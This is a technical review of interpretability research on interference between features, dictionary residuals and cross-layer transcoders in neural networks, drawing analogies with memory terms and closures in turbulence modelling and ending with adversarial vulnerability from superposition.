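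Sharma and colleagues find two regimes in trained networks. When inputs are dense, the networks behave almost linearly. When inputs are sparse, the networks use a region of the state space where stored inputs cause no interference, such as the side facing away from the readout in this example. The angles between features change abruptly between the two regimes, and the spectral radius drops, so the state fades faster from step to step.

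Longer delays leave room for fewer features. Shi and colleagues point out that keeping $d$ features for a delay of $\tau$ steps means storing $d(\tau+1)$ combinations of feature and age. Networks with a two-dimensional state kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and only one with longer delays. The first three cases require 5, 6 and 6 combinations, so the capacity stays almost constant while the number of features falls. The networks also tended to keep a feature for the full delay or drop it, which makes sense because a feature lost before it is due is useless.

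### Memory kernels in the theory of training

Exact memory kernels also appear in the theory of how wide networks learn. Dynamical mean-field theory, which physicists developed for disordered magnets, replaces a huge network of randomly connected units with one typical unit driven by noise and by its own past. Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan applied it in 2022 to deep networks trained by gradient descent. In outline, the input to a typical neuron at training time $t$ is

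$$u(t) = \xi(t) + \int_0^t R(t,s)\,g(s)\,ds,$$

where $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with correlations over time, $g(s)$ is the error signal that the neuron received at time $s$, and $R$ is a memory kernel. Part of the kernel comes from the weight changes that training has accumulated. The rest arises because the same random initial weights carry activations forward and error signals backward, so the two become correlated, for the same reason that repeated readouts through a fixed $W$ do. The noise and the kernel both depend on averages over all neurons, so one has to solve for everything together. The equations become exact as the width goes to infinity. Time in them is training time, however, so the kernel describes how past updates affect present learning, and it doesn't describe how one layer's features affect those of a later layer in a finished model.

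## What has been measured in trained networks?

The exact results in the previous section require known feature directions, either designed or drawn at random. In a trained network, researchers can only estimate these directions. So far they have mostly measured the residuals that dictionaries leave behind and the virtual weights between estimated features. They have also replaced a network's layers with estimated features and tested how well the modified network still works.

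### Two definitions of an interference weight

Olah and colleagues define an interference weight in two ways. The first compares the network with an imagined larger one in which every feature has its own dimension:

$$U^{\text{int}}_{ij} = U^{\text{observed}}_{ij} - U^{\text{ideal}}_{ij}.$$

The second removes a single virtual weight and measures the change in the loss, the error that training minimises:

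$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{without } U_{ij}) - L(\text{with } U_{ij}).$$

A weight counts as interference if $\Delta L$ is zero or negative, meaning the network does at least as well without it. Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and the network has learned 0.8. By the first definition, the interference in this weight is −0.2. By the second, the whole weight is real as long as removing it would increase the loss.

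Neither definition is practical for a large model. Ten million features form 100 trillion ordered pairs. The first definition requires storing and training a weight for every pair, and the second requires testing each pair separately.

Olah and colleagues deliberately stopped training the two copies of the 100-feature toy model early. At that point, the copies' real weights agreed but their interference weights did not. When training was allowed to finish, the real weights agreed perfectly. The interference weights became more orderly but still differed between the two runs.

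Interference weights are therefore random in the sense that they vary from one training run to another, but within a finished network each has the same value on every input. Physicists call this kind of fixed randomness quenched disorder. The noise term in the Mori-Zwanzig equation is different because it comes from an unknown starting state, while the equations themselves are fixed. So comparing two runs shows that the data did not determine these weights, but it doesn't show that their effects on a given input look like noise.

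### A transformer written out in virtual weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which they trained on real English text and computer code. They then trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its feed-forward block. The transformer's residual stream has 256 dimensions, so both numbers happen to match the example above.

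They then multiplied out the paths between input tokens, token positions, transcoder features and output tokens. This produced 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred for every original parameter. The network has no normalisation step, so each path is a fixed product of matrices. The expanded model reproduces the original exactly when it includes the transcoder's reconstruction residual.

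They scored the weights in two ways. Helpfulness is the $\Delta L$ of the second definition. Effectiveness measures how far the network's predictions would move if the weight were gone, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that goes directly to output token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation at the source of the weight and $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to token $j$. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. Its unit is the nat, which is also the unit of the loss.

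One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the final "E" must be predicted after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. But its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". Under the formula, a large weight can have low effectiveness if the token it favours is improbable. With $s = 1$, a weight of 2 has an effectiveness of 0.42 nats towards a token that already has a probability of 0.3, but only 0.000002 nats towards a token with a probability of one in a million.

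The other parts of the network also make odd predictions here. Taken alone, the direct path from the current token and its position scores " Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the feed-forward block scores "ATION" highest. The network predicts "E" because all three give it a fairly high score. The final step, which turns scores into probabilities, suppresses isolated mistakes much as a ReLU with a negative bias suppresses small interference.

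Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text not used in training. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did far worse, because a weight's size does not reliably indicate whether it is meaningful. For example, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text go to plausible Chinese characters, but those from a feature for the endings of French words go to Arabic script.

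They also estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights. On average, 47.6% of them helped, roughly 40% hurt, and the rest did nothing. But the total benefit from the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones, and 2.4% of the weights supplied 90% of the benefit.

So in this network, one can ignore most virtual weights without a closure. Keeping 15% of them still leaves about 50 million, though, and pruning to the size of the original network badly damages the predictions. Turner and colleagues suspect that better features would help more than a better way of scoring weights. Their experiment used a single layer, so it can't show whether the small errors from pruning would build up with depth.

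### Noise or structured coupling?

In aggregate, the interference weights look like noise. The virtual weights from "IN" to the output tokens roughly follow a bell curve, as the overlaps between random directions would. If their effects were also random and independent, one could replace the sum of many weights with a random number of the right size. One of Turner and colleagues' examples shows that this substitution can be badly wrong.

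One measured feature is active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from token positions, which makes little sense for such a feature. Position reaches it both directly and through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. Across 271 stretches of text, a straight-line fit of one contribution to the other has a slope of −0.993 and explains 91% of the variance. Their sum is at most about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature.

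Treating the two contributions as independent noise with their measured variances would overestimate the variance of their sum by a factor of about 22. This feature was chosen as an illustration, and one example doesn't show how common such cancellation is. But it shows that a closure for dropped weights has to account for the correlations between them as well as their typical size. Scoring one weight at a time can't detect this, because removing one of two cancelling contributions would leave the other uncancelled, while removing both would change very little.

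All of this interference is coupling between recorded variables, so no closure is needed. The only unresolved quantity in the expanded model is the transcoder's residual, which Turner and colleagues pass through without scoring.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined the virtual weights of 1,000 features in an 18-layer transformer. A significant proportion of the positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. They call this only suggestive of interference, because text that activates both features might not have appeared in the sample.

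### What a dictionary leaves behind

If a dictionary misses part of an activation vector, the next layer still receives that part. How much of it can be inferred from what the dictionary captures?

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map from the activation vector $h$ to the reconstruction residual $r$, using published sparse autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. On about 97,000 held-out activations, the map's $R^2$, the share of variance explained, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for larger dictionaries. A linear prediction of the residual's squared length had a higher $R^2$, between 0.70 and 0.95. Results were weakest in the first and last few layers.

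This prediction uses the whole activation vector, which already contains the residual, whereas a closure has only the recorded features. Its accuracy therefore doesn't mean there is little need for a closure. For example, if the activation is $h = (a, b)$ and the dictionary contains only the first direction, the recorded feature is $a$ and the residual is $(0, b)$. A linear map from $h$ recovers the residual perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1. If $a$ and $b$ are independent, predicting the residual from $a$ alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.

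A high $R^2$ from the full activation therefore means that the dictionary consistently misses certain directions. This suggests that the dictionary lacks some features, which would then be unresolved.

The result for the squared length supports the same reading. Suppose the residual is a sum of missing features with perpendicular directions $w_i$, each of which is either absent or present with a fixed strength $s_i$. Its squared length is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features that are present. Now define a single vector $a = \sum_i s_i w_i$. Then

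$$a \cdot r = \sum_i s_i f_i = \sum_i f_i^2 = |r|^2,$$

because each $f_i$ is either 0 or $s_i$. If the missing directions are also perpendicular to the recorded ones, $a\cdot h$ gives the same value. A residual made of sparse, nearly perpendicular features should therefore have a length that is easy to predict from $h$. In turbulence modelling, the k-epsilon model similarly tracks the energy of the unresolved eddies without tracking the eddies themselves. A modeller doesn't have the full flow, though, and Engels and colleagues did not predict the length from the list of feature values. The number of active features, one simple summary of that list, predicted it much less well than the activation did.

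The part of the residual that no linear map predicts seems to behave differently. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features was fixed. Engels and colleagues suggest that much of it comes from the autoencoder assigning wrong values to features already in its dictionary. Such errors are mismeasurements of known variables rather than effects of hidden ones. To test the distinction, they trained new autoencoders on each part separately. The one trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained and the other left 59%, so the two parts do differ, but not sharply. Both parts worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

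One of their experiments does start from dictionary outputs instead of the full activation. For layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, they tried to predict the residual from other dictionaries' reconstructions of the immediately preceding attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream. These predictions explained only 6% to 10% of the variance.

This is the closest of their measurements to a memory term, since earlier features help to predict what the present dictionary misses. But the 6% to 10% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the memory. Some of it may not be memory, because Engels and colleagues did not first account for everything that the present features can predict, which the regression test for memory would do. A better model might also explain more, because they used each source separately and only linear maps.

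The residual also depends on the dictionary. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (ICML 2026) compares dictionaries trained from different random starts. In a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, the reconstruction error levelled off after 20 passes through the data. Agreement between the dictionaries kept improving for more than 1,000 passes, and even then the average similarity of matched directions was only 0.73. Two dictionaries can therefore leave residuals of the same size while disagreeing about the features. Shi and colleagues mention that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A small residual does not establish that the resolved variables are the ones the network itself uses, and a memory term measured with one dictionary may not carry over to another.

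### Are residuals worse than random errors?

A noise model for the residual must specify the residual's direction as well as its size. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological.

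The explanation turned out to be fairly ordinary. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, point out that real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A vector drawn evenly from all directions puts much of its length where activations hardly vary, and the later layers respond less to it. As a fairer comparison, they used the difference between two activations, either real ones or random ones with the same covariance. (An earlier attempt at a better baseline, by Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, had pointed from the original activation towards another one. This partly erased the original, which has a large effect of its own.)

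The residuals no longer looked pathological against the new baselines. At layer 6, their effect was nearly the same as that of random errors with the right covariance. The match varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

In a closure, independent noise on each coordinate would therefore be a poor substitute for the residual. Noise with the covariance of real activations is much better, at least for matching the average effect on predictions. The experiment did not test whether such noise disrupts predictions on the same inputs as the true residual. Engels and colleagues found that large dictionaries reconstruct mostly the same tokens poorly as small ones do, so the size of the noise should depend on the input.

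### Error nodes

Researchers who trace computations through a network can't drop the residual, because later features depend on it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, therefore gives the residual its own nodes in circuit diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues do the same in their attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt contribute to one another and to the output. The strength of an arrow in these graphs is the source feature's activation multiplied by its virtual weight on that prompt.

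In these graphs, an error node has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. Ameisen and colleagues write that such nodes "pop out of nowhere". The noise term in the Mori-Zwanzig equation similarly influences the resolved variables and has no source among them. But the equation has a separate memory term for the effect of whatever part of the residual came from earlier features. An error node combines memory and noise, so a large one may contain a good deal of untraced memory.

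One way to run a network with features in place of its feed-forward blocks is the full replacement model, in which each layer receives the approximate output of earlier layers, with no residuals added to correct it. This resembles an a posteriori test of a turbulence closure because errors can compound. When Ameisen and colleagues used their largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of their test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

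*DifFRACT* (2026) replaces 32 feed-forward blocks in an image-generating diffusion model with transcoders. It warns that here, too, small errors in each block can compound over 16 layers and four rounds of image refinement. Good scores for individual blocks therefore don't establish that the replacements work together.

The local replacement model adds back the residuals recorded on one prompt as constants and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors, so it matches the original model exactly on that prompt. The attribution graphs describe this version. It is exact much as the Mori-Zwanzig equation is exact when the true noise is supplied, so the match doesn't show whether the features explain the computation.

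Dictionary features sometimes explain very little. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The dictionary's training data contained little text of this kind. Learned turbulence closures likewise lose accuracy in flow states that were rare in their training data.

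### Cross-layer transcoders as a memory term

Ameisen and colleagues reduced the influence of error nodes with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature writes to its own layer and to every later one. It approximates the feed-forward output $y_l$ at layer $l$ by

$$\hat y_l = \sum_{k=1}^{l} D_{k\to l}\, a_k,$$

where $a_k$ is the list of feature values at layer $k$, and the matrix $D_{k\to l}$ contains the directions in which those features write to layer $l$. The term with $k = l$ depends on the present features, like a Markov term. The others depend on features from earlier layers, like a memory term. As in Venturi and Li's equation for layered networks, each pair of layers has its own operator.

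To compare this with a separate transcoder for each layer, Ameisen and colleagues used two scores. The replacement score is the share of the influence from input to output that travels along paths without error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit, by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than an error node. They give both scores for an example prompt, and the average path length for another:

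| | Separate transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Average path length, in steps | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The cross-layer version also did better on average over a larger set of prompts. This result has several possible explanations, one of which is that the network has a memory across layers and the cross-layer transcoder captures it.

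The completeness score hardly changed, so the inputs to a typical node are about as well explained as before, but the average path shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3. If 78% of the influence at each step avoids error nodes, then $0.78^{3.7}$, or 40%, avoids them over a path of average length. With 80% and 2.3 steps, the result is 60%. These estimates are close to the measured 37% and 61%, although the path lengths come from a different prompt and real paths vary in length. Shorter paths could therefore account for nearly all of the improvement.

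The cross-layer transcoder shortens the paths by merging repeated features. When the model completed an analogy about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives this merging as the main reason for the design, since separate transcoders tend to learn the same feature again at each layer.

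Merging repeated features creates a memory term even when there is no hidden process. Suppose a feature keeps the value $v$ through three layers, and each feed-forward block writes $0.5v$ along some direction. If a dictionary lists the feature at every layer, each write can be computed from the present value. For the same network, a dictionary that lists the feature only at layer 1 makes the writes at layers 2 and 3 depend on a value from one and two layers earlier. The memory is real for this second choice of variables, but it arises because the later lists omit a feature that is still in the residual stream.

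Model size may also play a part, because for the 18-layer network a cross-layer transcoder has about nine times as many decoder parameters as separate transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues report that the cross-layer transcoder is better on some measures and comparable on others when both are trained with the same amount of compute. This result is weaker than the one for tracer particles in turbulence, where de Wit and colleagues compared models with and without memory that had the same number of weights.

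*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds that the two kinds of transcoder work about equally well in an image classifier, so the advantage does not appear everywhere. Both stay close to the original when they replace only the late layers but get worse when they replace every layer for every image patch.

### Skipping the intermediate steps

A more serious objection is that a cross-layer transcoder may invent direct connections that the network doesn't have. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, also presented at ICML in 2026, demonstrates this in a network whose computation is known. A forum post of the same title gives the details. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. The first layer has four neurons:

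$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same is true of $g$ and $h$ for $c$ and $d$. The second layer then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The four intermediate values determine the answer, so a description in terms of the present values needs no memory term. The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but under enough pressure to use few features, it used none in the second layer. Instead, it learned a lookup table in the first layer and wrote the final answer directly from there. In closure terms, it had moved the whole computation into the memory term. Cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the real network, but no one would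 expect this from the transcoder's description.

The training objective encourages this because it penalises each active feature according to the length of all its writing directions joined into one vector. For a feature that writes equally strongly to several layers, that length grows with the square root of the number of layers. The penalty for writing to nine layers is therefore only three times the penalty for writing to one, while nine separate features would incur nine times the penalty.

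In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in most later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, nearly all the contributions to the output came from features in the first two layers. This fits the prediction but doesn't prove it, since nobody knows the true computation in these models. According to the post, the cross-layer version may sometimes be right, and the separate transcoders may be the ones that show structure that the model doesn't have.

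The toy example is still enough to show that a good fit from earlier layers is not evidence of memory.

### Do disturbances fade or grow with depth?

How long any real memory lasts depends on how strongly later layers respond to the unresolved part of the residual stream. The skip connection copies that part forward, but the response may weaken with depth. In many models the norm of the stream grows roughly exponentially with depth, and each block rescales the stream before reading it. If the norm grew by 5% per layer, a component that no layer renewed would lose half its relative size in about 14 layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this is why networks keep amplifying information that later layers still use. A missing feature that the network amplifies would not fade this way.

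Layers may also actively correct disturbances. In GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim perturbed the layer 6 activations by increasing amounts and measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. The divergence stayed nearly flat for small perturbations, then rose roughly linearly. Heimersheim and Mendel had seen the same pattern earlier and called it an activation plateau.

A flat start to the curve does not by itself show that the network corrects small disturbances, because a network that corrected nothing would also produce one. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the disturbance, so a disturbance one tenth as long gives one hundredth of the divergence. This is why the effectiveness formula contains $w^2$.

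*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compares real activations with artificial ones built from autoencoder features with realistic statistics. Only the real activations were surrounded by plateaus. The square law would apply to both kinds, so it can't explain the difference. Something about real activations seems to make the model tolerate small changes around them, and combining features with the right statistics doesn't reproduce it. This agrees with the self-correcting paths that Fernando and Guitchounts observed in the lower layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

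The evidence that plateaus protect a network from a dictionary's residual is mixed. Lee and Heimersheim found that pushes along the residual of an ordinary autoencoder had almost the same effect at every length as pushes along their random baseline, so the model was not especially robust to residuals. For autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions, pushes along the residual had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the effect rose steeply. The average distance between two real activations was 82. The errors of such a dictionary lie where the later layers react little, which would also weaken the memory that passes through them.

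Ameisen and colleagues applied the same disturbance to the original network and its local replacement, and measured how much their responses differed. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the mean squared difference was already about 40% of the size of the response. The disagreement grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the responses.

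This growth is compatible with damping in the real network. If the real network shrank a disturbance by 10% per layer and the replacement model enlarged it by 10%, after ten layers the disturbance would be 0.35 times its initial size in the real network and 2.6 times in the replacement. The replacement model also keeps the normalisation factors fixed, which Ameisen and colleagues suspect causes much of the error in size. Predictions were better for individual features. When they removed features one at a time on 20 prompts, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs had predicted.

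The local replacement model also keeps every residual at the value recorded before the disturbance. In the real network, changing a feature changes the later residuals, which then affect later features. The replacement model omits this feedback through unresolved variables, the same kind that produces a Mori-Zwanzig memory term, so some of the growing disagreement must come from missing memory. These measurements can't be used to tell how much. Restoring the true change in the residual at every layer would remove the disagreement by construction, apart from the effect of normalisation. Restoring it at one layer at a time would be more informative, because it would show where the missing feedback enters and how many layers it lasts.

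## Where does the comparison with turbulence break down?

Turbulence closures rely on eddies having sizes, on the same equation holding at every moment, and on the nonlinear term moving energy around without creating any. A network's features have at best loose substitutes for these properties. Unlike eddies, features are also arranged by training.

### Features have no agreed scale

A turbulence modeller chooses which motions to resolve by their length scale, and refining the grid lowers the cutoff predictably. Neural network features have no such natural order, so a researcher who wants to keep 1,000 of 10,000 features needs some other rule, and different rules keep different features.

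Greenspan and colleagues hope that renormalisation can supply the missing order. A renormalisation step averages over the finest variables still in the description, then rescales what is left so that the large-scale predictions stay correct. When physicists repeat the step, they call the quantities that grow relevant and those that shrink irrelevant. The paper suggests several scales along which one might do this in a network:

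| Candidate scale | Coarse end | Fine end |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level in an image-generating diffusion model | Overall composition | Textures and edges |
| Context length in text | Topic, speaker and tone | Grammar and individual words |
| Eigenvalues of a kernel (a measure of how similar two inputs look to the network) | Patterns with large eigenvalues | Patterns with small eigenvalues |
| Dictionary size | One feature for scientists | Separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer |

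Greenspan and colleagues don't choose between these candidates. They warn that a setting such as dictionary size is not itself a direction for coarse-graining, and they suspect that a network's natural scale, if it has one, combines several of the candidates. The ambiguity may matter less than it seems, because in physics many coarse-graining schemes lead to the same large-scale theory.

The paper's ultimate goal is a guarantee that, if the kept features are held fixed, changes to the dropped ones cannot move a chosen output by more than a stated amount. Current dictionaries offer no such guarantee. But the paper is a research agenda and does not coarse-grain a trained model. It calls for a toy model of renormalisation and a general tool, comparable to the sparse autoencoder, that would extract features at an adjustable resolution. It also acknowledges that finding natural scales is largely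 a matter of experiment and that guarantees proved in idealised cases may weaken in real models.

One result that Greenspan and colleagues review does look like a closure. Jessica Howard, Ro Jefferson, Anindita Maiti and Zohar Ringel studied Gaussian process regression, a mathematical model of very wide networks, and removed the kernel patterns whose eigenvalues are so small that the patterns can't be learned from the available data. Removing them changes only the assumed noise variance, which in the simplest case increases by the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. With a noise variance of 0.1 and 100 data points, patterns with eigenvalues well below 0.001 are unlearnable, and discarding 10,000 of them at 0.00001 each raises the noise variance to about 0.2. An eddy viscosity similarly summarises many small eddies in one coefficient. However, this result concerns what a network can learn from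 limited data, not interference between features in a finished model.

### Layers are few and all different

A fluid simulation can run for a million steps under one equation, so a modeller can fit a closure to one long run and reuse it. A transformer has a few dozen layers with different weights, so each pair of layers needs its own memory operator in the Mori-Zwanzig equation for layers given earlier.

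Long-time limits also fail, because replacing a memory term with friction assumes the memory has had time to build up fully. If an unresolved component loses half its influence every 14 layers, as in an earlier example, a fifth of that influence remains after 32 layers, when the network has already produced its output.

Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, looked for signs of steady coarse-graining with depth. They trained a network of six residual blocks, without attention, to fill in masked tokens in random sequences drawn from a 16-token vocabulary. They measured the effective rank of the residual stream, which is roughly the number of directions in use. For sequences in which a token's influence fades within about five tokens, the effective rank fell from 14.4 at the input to 1.7 after the last block. For sequences with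 longer memory, it did not fall. Most of the change in how the network arranged its inputs happened at one or two layers, so depth did not act like a uniform cascade even in this simple network.

Haggi-Mani and Rish take the difference between the two kinds of sequence as evidence that the network discards irrelevant variables and keeps relevant ones, but their setup doesn't support this. Without attention, a masked position receives no information about its neighbours, so the best prediction is the same at every masked position, as they point out. The training loss counted only masked positions, but they measured the rank on text without masks. The loss therefore didn't reward the network for keeping or discarding anything at the positions they measured.

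The lack of a fixed law is mostly an inconvenience, though. A researcher can average over millions of inputs instead of over a long run, and can restart the network from any layer with any activations, which is impossible with a laboratory flow. The exact equation still holds when every layer is different, but it takes more fitting. The same weights also apply at every token position, so a single closure has a better chance of working across positions than across layers.

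### No known quantity plays the part of energy

In a closed container, the nonlinear term of the Navier-Stokes equation only moves energy between places and between eddy sizes, so any energy the resolved eddies lose through it goes to the unresolved ones. Lilly could therefore estimate Smagorinsky's coefficient from the energy cascade, without fitting it to a particular flow.

The obvious candidate for energy in a transformer is the squared length of the residual stream. When a layer adds its output $F$ to the stream $h$, this becomes

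$$|h + F|^2 = |h|^2 + 2\,h\cdot F + |F|^2.$$

Nothing fixes the middle term, so a layer can raise or lower the total by any amount. Normalisation rescales the vector that each block reads to a set length, but it doesn't determine how that length is divided among the features.

Training does have conserved quantities in some very small networks. Greenspan and colleagues mention work by Daniel Kunin and others that derives them for networks with a single hidden neuron. The simplest case multiplies the input by weights $w$ and the result by a number $a$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $aw$, then gradient descent in small steps gives

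$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\,w\cdot g, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -\,a\,g,$$

so $a^2$ and $|w|^2$ change at the same rate, and their difference stays constant. But this constrains the weights during training, and a closure for features needs a constraint on activations from layer to layer.

A modeller can instead require a coarse description to preserve chosen measurements, such as performance at next-token prediction, within an error budget, as Greenspan and colleagues want to do. This requirement could serve some of the same purpose as the energy constraint in turbulence, where Jakhar and colleagues found a stable closure only after they required the right energy transfer as well as the right stress. It would help modellers reject bad closures for features, but it would not give them a coefficient in advance the way the cascade did for Lilly.

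### Training arranges the interference

Small eddies have no function and depend little on what stirred the fluid. But training adjusts a network's feature directions together with the weights that read them, and it tends to put large overlaps between features where they do little harm.

Olah and colleagues, for example, trained a toy model on two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets were never active together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. The overlaps between the sets did not increase the training loss.

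A measure of interference should therefore account for how often features are active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) multiplies the overlap of two directions by the average product of the two feature values. For features that are either 0 or 1, this is the overlap times the probability that both are active. Two such features with an overlap of 0.5 that are both active once in a million inputs score 0.0000005. Two with an overlap of 0.06 that are both active once in a hundred inputs score 1,200 times as much, so ranking pairs by overlap alone would put these two pairs in the wrong order.

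Training can also make interference useful. Prieto and colleagues explain why weight decay, which penalises large weights, encourages this. A network that relies on a ReLU to remove interference needs each feature direction to have a length of about 1, so 10,000 features need a total squared weight of about 10,000. If the features are strongly correlated, the network can instead project them onto the 1,000 combinations that vary most and let related features reinforce one another. This reduces the total squared weight to 1,000, so weight decay favours it. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) likewise distinguishes incidental interference from sharing that reflects structure in the data, and argues that treating features as independent directions loses information.

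How much the data determine the arrangement of features seems to vary between networks. In Olah and colleagues' first toy model, the interference weights of two training runs were unrelated. In image classifiers, however, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that the overlaps between class directions had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 across training runs. Correlations in the data probably explain the difference. In the 2025 paper's synthetic experiments, strongly correlated inputs forced almost the same arrangement in every run, while uncorrelated inputs left it free to vary.

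Feature directions therefore can't be treated as random, but a closure is still possible. The arrangement of the directions is fixed once training ends, and its statistics can be measured. Turbulent eddies aren't independent of the resolved flow either, since the energy transfer depends on how small structures align with it. If the data determine most of the arrangement, a closure fitted to one network might also work in another trained on similar data, though this is only a conjecture.

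### Some inputs are chosen to do harm

A network's input may come from someone who wants the network to fail, whereas nobody arranges small eddies to defeat a turbulence model. Adversarial examples usually cause failure through a change so small that a person would not notice it or would still give the same answer. The 16 features picked earlier for their overlap with a single target show how interference could cause such failures, and the theorems on worst-case inputs give the extra width a network needs to withstand them.

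Stevinson and colleagues work out the best attack for a simple linear case. Each input coordinate $x_i$ is evidence for class $i$, the class directions share too few dimensions, and the network picks the class with the highest score. To push the network from class $j$ to class $k$ with the smallest change, an attacker changes coordinate $i$ in proportion to

$$w_i\cdot(w_k - w_j).$$

If the directions were perpendicular, only the evidence for $j$ and $k$ would change. Otherwise, the attacker also uses classes unrelated to $j$ or $k$.

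Take four classes whose directions point right, up, left and down in a plane. The score of class 1 is then $x_1 - x_3$, and that of class 2 is $x_2 - x_4$. To get from class 1 to class 2, the formula lowers $x_1$ and $x_4$ and raises $x_2$ and $x_3$, all by the same amount:

| | Evidence for classes 1 to 4 | Scores of classes 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.60, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.40 |
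| After changes of 0.04 | 0.56, 0.54, 0.14, 0.06 | 0.42, 0.48 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now picks class 2. Superposition does not always cause this error. With three classes at 120 degrees, each score is $1.5x_i$ minus half the total evidence, so the scores always rank the classes correctly. Whether the error can occur depends on how the classes are arranged as well as on the shortage of dimensions.

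In Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic experiments, a standard attack algorithm found changes that closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Attacks made for one network worked on another 98% of the time when correlated data had given both networks the same arrangement, and 5% of the time when the data were uncorrelated. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

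They then trained vision transformers on 10 classes of images with a narrow layer before the output. For each attack, they compared the change in the uninvolved classes' scores with the change the overlaps predict. The correlation was 0.89 with 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. The high correlation with 2 dimensions is partly built in, because an attack can move the activation only within a plane, and a successful one has to move it in roughly the predicted direction, so the other scores follow the overlaps more or less automatically. The weak correlation with 10 dimensions suggests that attacks on a classifier with enough dimensions mostly exploit something other than the overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but leave open whether it is necessary.

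Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Elhage and colleagues had already found that the vulnerability of their toy models more than triples as superposition forms. Gorton and Lewis reproduced this with 100 features in 20 dimensions and also tested whether making models less vulnerable reduces superposition. Training the models on adversarial examples reduced the number of features stored per dimension, and the average interference was half that of ordinary models. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, which makes sense because each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other.

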